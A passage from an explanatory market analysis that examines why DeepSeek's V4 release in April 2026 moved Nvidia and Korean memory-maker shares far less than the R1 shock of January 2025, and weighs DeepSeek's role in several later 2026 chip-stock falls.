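The difference between R1 and V4 was smaller than this suggests. R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, in September 2024, so by that measure R1 was also a few months behind. It looked more impressive because investors compared it with what customers could buy at the time, and o1 was still the best reasoning model OpenAI sold. DeepSeek also had no reputation for building such models.

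V4's lag is also a better explanation for some companies than for others. It matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because customers with hard problems will pay more for a better model. It matters much less to a chipmaker. Suppose a developer matched the quality of last autumn's models with a tenth of the chips. That would be frightening for Nvidia even though the model was six months behind, because other developers could apply the method to their newest models. Nvidia's shareholders should therefore have asked how much computing power V4 saved compared with other models of similar quality. DeepSeek reported large savings on long texts, where V4-Pro used 27% of its predecessor's computing power and V4-Flash used 10%, according to Business Today. Nvidia still closed at a record, so the investors who heard about those savings probably expected people to use the spare computing power for longer texts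 and more agents. DeepSeek encouraged that view by recommending V4 for agents, which need more computing power than chatbots, according to CP24.

Business Today considered the gradual weakening of Nvidia's software advantage a bigger concern than V4 itself. When a danger grows over several models and years, investors have no particular day on which to sell.

### Did rising capital spending protect Nvidia?

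Nvidia's largest customers were spending far more by 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In February 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. This money also pays for buildings, power equipment and much else, but a large part goes to Nvidia and its suppliers.

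Higher budgets alone can't explain why investors stayed calm in April 2026, because Meta had raised its own budget one trading day before the January 2025 fall. Budgets are only plans, and investors had worried both in January 2025 and in February 2026 that customers would abandon them.

By April 2026, the customers had seen R1, had a year to study DeepSeek's methods, and then increased their spending by more than half. This made it much less plausible that they would cut orders because of V4.

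Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta did not cut their spending plans afterwards either. In October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total was as much as $740 billion, around $90 billion more than in February. Investors could not have known this on 24 April, but those who ignored V4 were right about spending that year.

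The explanations overlap too much to measure separately. An investor might have believed at the same time that V4 was unsurprising, a few months behind and irrelevant to Microsoft's orders. The customers' record probably matters most, because it counters the fear that drove the January 2025 sell-off. It also helps explain why investors treated a large improvement in efficiency as harmless to Nvidia. V4's lag and Nvidia's lower valuation can explain only a little of the difference.

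### Korean shares on 23 June

South Korean shares fell so sharply on 23 June that the exchange halted trading. The KOSPI, the country's main index, lost 9.99%. Samsung Electronics lost 12.31% and SK hynix 12.47%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks drop nearly 10 pct on big tech sell-offs* (2026). The two companies make most of the fast memory that AI accelerators need. A German article published the same day, *Micron, Samsung, Infineon* (2026), had "Angst vor Deepseek 2.0?" ("Fear of DeepSeek 2.0?") in its headline.

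Other reports gave other causes. Xinhua listed the cost of AI infrastructure in the United States, SpaceX's plan to issue bonds, and falling technology shares in New York. It did not mention DeepSeek. wallstreetONLINE's *Halbleiter-Crash* (2026) blamed fear of higher American interest rates and the huge investments in AI. In *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%*, Jun (2026) attributed the selling to foreign investors taking profits and said explicitly that the wider economy was not the cause.

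Jun and wallstreetONLINE can't both be entirely right, and reporters on deadline are partly guessing. But DeepSeek is an unlikely cause, given which shares fell. Hyundai Motor lost 12.05%, nearly as much as Samsung, and a shipbuilder lost 7.55%. A cheap AI model doesn't explain why investors would sell shares in a carmaker. V4 was also two months old by then. "Deepseek 2.0" in the German headline is mainly shorthand for another sudden slump in chip shares, which the company's name had come to mean in January 2025.

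### DeepSeek's own chip on 7 July

Two weeks later, on 7 July, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was developing its own inference chip, citing three unnamed people. *Nvidia vorbörslich unter Druck* ("Nvidia under pressure before the open"; Fóri, 2026), an article in the German investment magazine Der Aktionär, linked nervousness in the markets to DeepSeek's plan. Its headline called the plan a "Großangriff", or major attack.

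Samsung's results were another reason for chip shares to be weak that morning. A Reuters headline that day linked them to a fall in Nasdaq futures, contracts that indicate where the index will open. Samsung had reported a record profit, but this did not calm investors who were already nervous about chips. If the whole sector was falling before the market opened, Nvidia would probably have fallen too, even if DeepSeek had no plans for a chip.

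The project was also far from threatening Nvidia. Reuters reported that DeepSeek was still talking to possible partners for design, manufacturing and memory. Designing a competitive chip usually takes years, and American rules keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign factories and restrict their supply of high-bandwidth memory. If DeepSeek succeeded anyway, Huawei would probably lose more than Nvidia. Huawei had about half of China's $50 billion market for AI chips and supplied DeepSeek, while Nvidia could not legally sell its best chips there. Alibaba and Baidu were already taking business from Huawei with their own chips.

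Nvidia had more reason to worry about American customers that might replace its chips with their own. OpenAI had unveiled its first inference chip, Jalapeno, in June, and Anthropic was considering making one. Both companies can buy Nvidia's best products, so their own chips would take orders that Nvidia could have won.

### Nvidia's financing plan and cheap models on 28 July

Samsung and SK hynix shares fell as much as 9.5% on 28 July, partly because of doubts about future demand for advanced chips and memory, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix slide amid Nvidia financing worries, China competition* (2026). The article attributed those doubts to low-cost AI models and China's progress in chipmaking. This explanation is much closer to the fear of January 2025 than any the reports gave for 23 June.

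But the report first cited a different worry, that Nvidia might provide $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI project. Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 5% on the news. A supplier that finances its customer makes the sale but can lose the money if the customer fails. The plan also raised the question of whether AI companies could still afford so many chips without Nvidia's help. Cheap Chinese models add to that concern because they limit what OpenAI can charge. They could have contributed to the fall in this way, but we can't tell from the report how much.

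### Memory makers in September

The closest parallel to January 2025 was a much smaller fall in September, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and cut the fast memory needed for intermediate results to a quarter. On Friday 11 September, SK hynix fell 2.2% and Samsung 3.5%, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026). As in 2025, a claim about efficiency made investors doubt that AI companies would need as much hardware.

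DeepSeek was again only one of several causes. Bloomberg also cited fear of higher American interest rates. *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026), a report from Taiwan, added weak technology shares in the United States, rising bond yields and more expensive oil. Bloomberg noted that both shares still often moved 5% or more in a day, so the falls were not unusual. DeepSeek's effect on a fall of 2% or 3% would be very hard to detect in an event study.

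The headlines overstated the saving, which, as 葉 pointed out, applied only to the store of intermediate results. Accelerators also have to hold the model itself, and V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. If the intermediate results and the model each fill half of a chip's memory, cutting the intermediate results to a quarter of their size reduces the total by 37.5%, not 75%. The operator may then use the free space to serve more customers at once and buy just as many chips as before. Some analysts expected cheaper inference to increase total demand for memory, the same argument Satya Nadella had made about computing.

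Most investors treated the news as a short-term setback, according to Bloomberg. Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer of Eugene Asset Management, thought the model could add to worries about chip demand for a while. He expected new models from companies such as Meta and OpenAI to matter more, because they would increase use of AI.

Low valuations also limited the damage. The Korean memory makers traded at about four times expected profit, while the companies in the Philadelphia semiconductor index traded at 19 times. By the same valuation formula, the cut of 0.7 percentage points in estimated growth that could account for Nvidia's whole fall in January 2025 would take less than 3% off a share at four times profit. The formula suits memory makers poorly, because their profits swing widely and such a low multiple usually means that investors expect a slump. But it illustrates why similar doubts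 can cause a crash in one share and barely move another whose price depends less on future growth.

### Nvidia's 9% fall in November

*Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell 9.26% to $181.60 on Thursday 5 November, its sharpest one-day fall since January 2025. DeepSeek had done nothing in particular that day, and the headline mentioned it only to compare the size of the falls. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that DeepSeek was involved again.

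Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described heavy selling that day in companies tied to building AI data centres. Ehsan's *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (2026) listed three causes for Nvidia's losses over the following week: a board investigation into Jensen Huang, a report that chips worth billions of dollars had reached China, and unexpectedly high inflation. None of these causes involves a cheap model. The report about chips in China even suggests that Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's products.

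The article's full headline also called the five-day fall "worse than the DeepSeek crash". The losses continued after Nvidia published strong results on 17 November and while it looked for a permanent chief executive. By 20 November the shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Concerns about Nvidia's leadership and the future of AI spending therefore caused a larger percentage fall in three weeks than DeepSeek had caused on 27 January 2025.

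Comparisons in dollars are less useful because Nvidia's value had grown since January 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% on 5 November, losing $447 billion of market value, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达收跌9.3%，市值单日蒸发4470亿美元* (2026). The same loss would have been almost 13% in January 2025, when the company was worth $3.49 trillion. The same newspaper had reported in late August that Nvidia gained $441.5 billion in one day. A repeat of the 17% fall on the day of V4's release would have erased about $860 billion.
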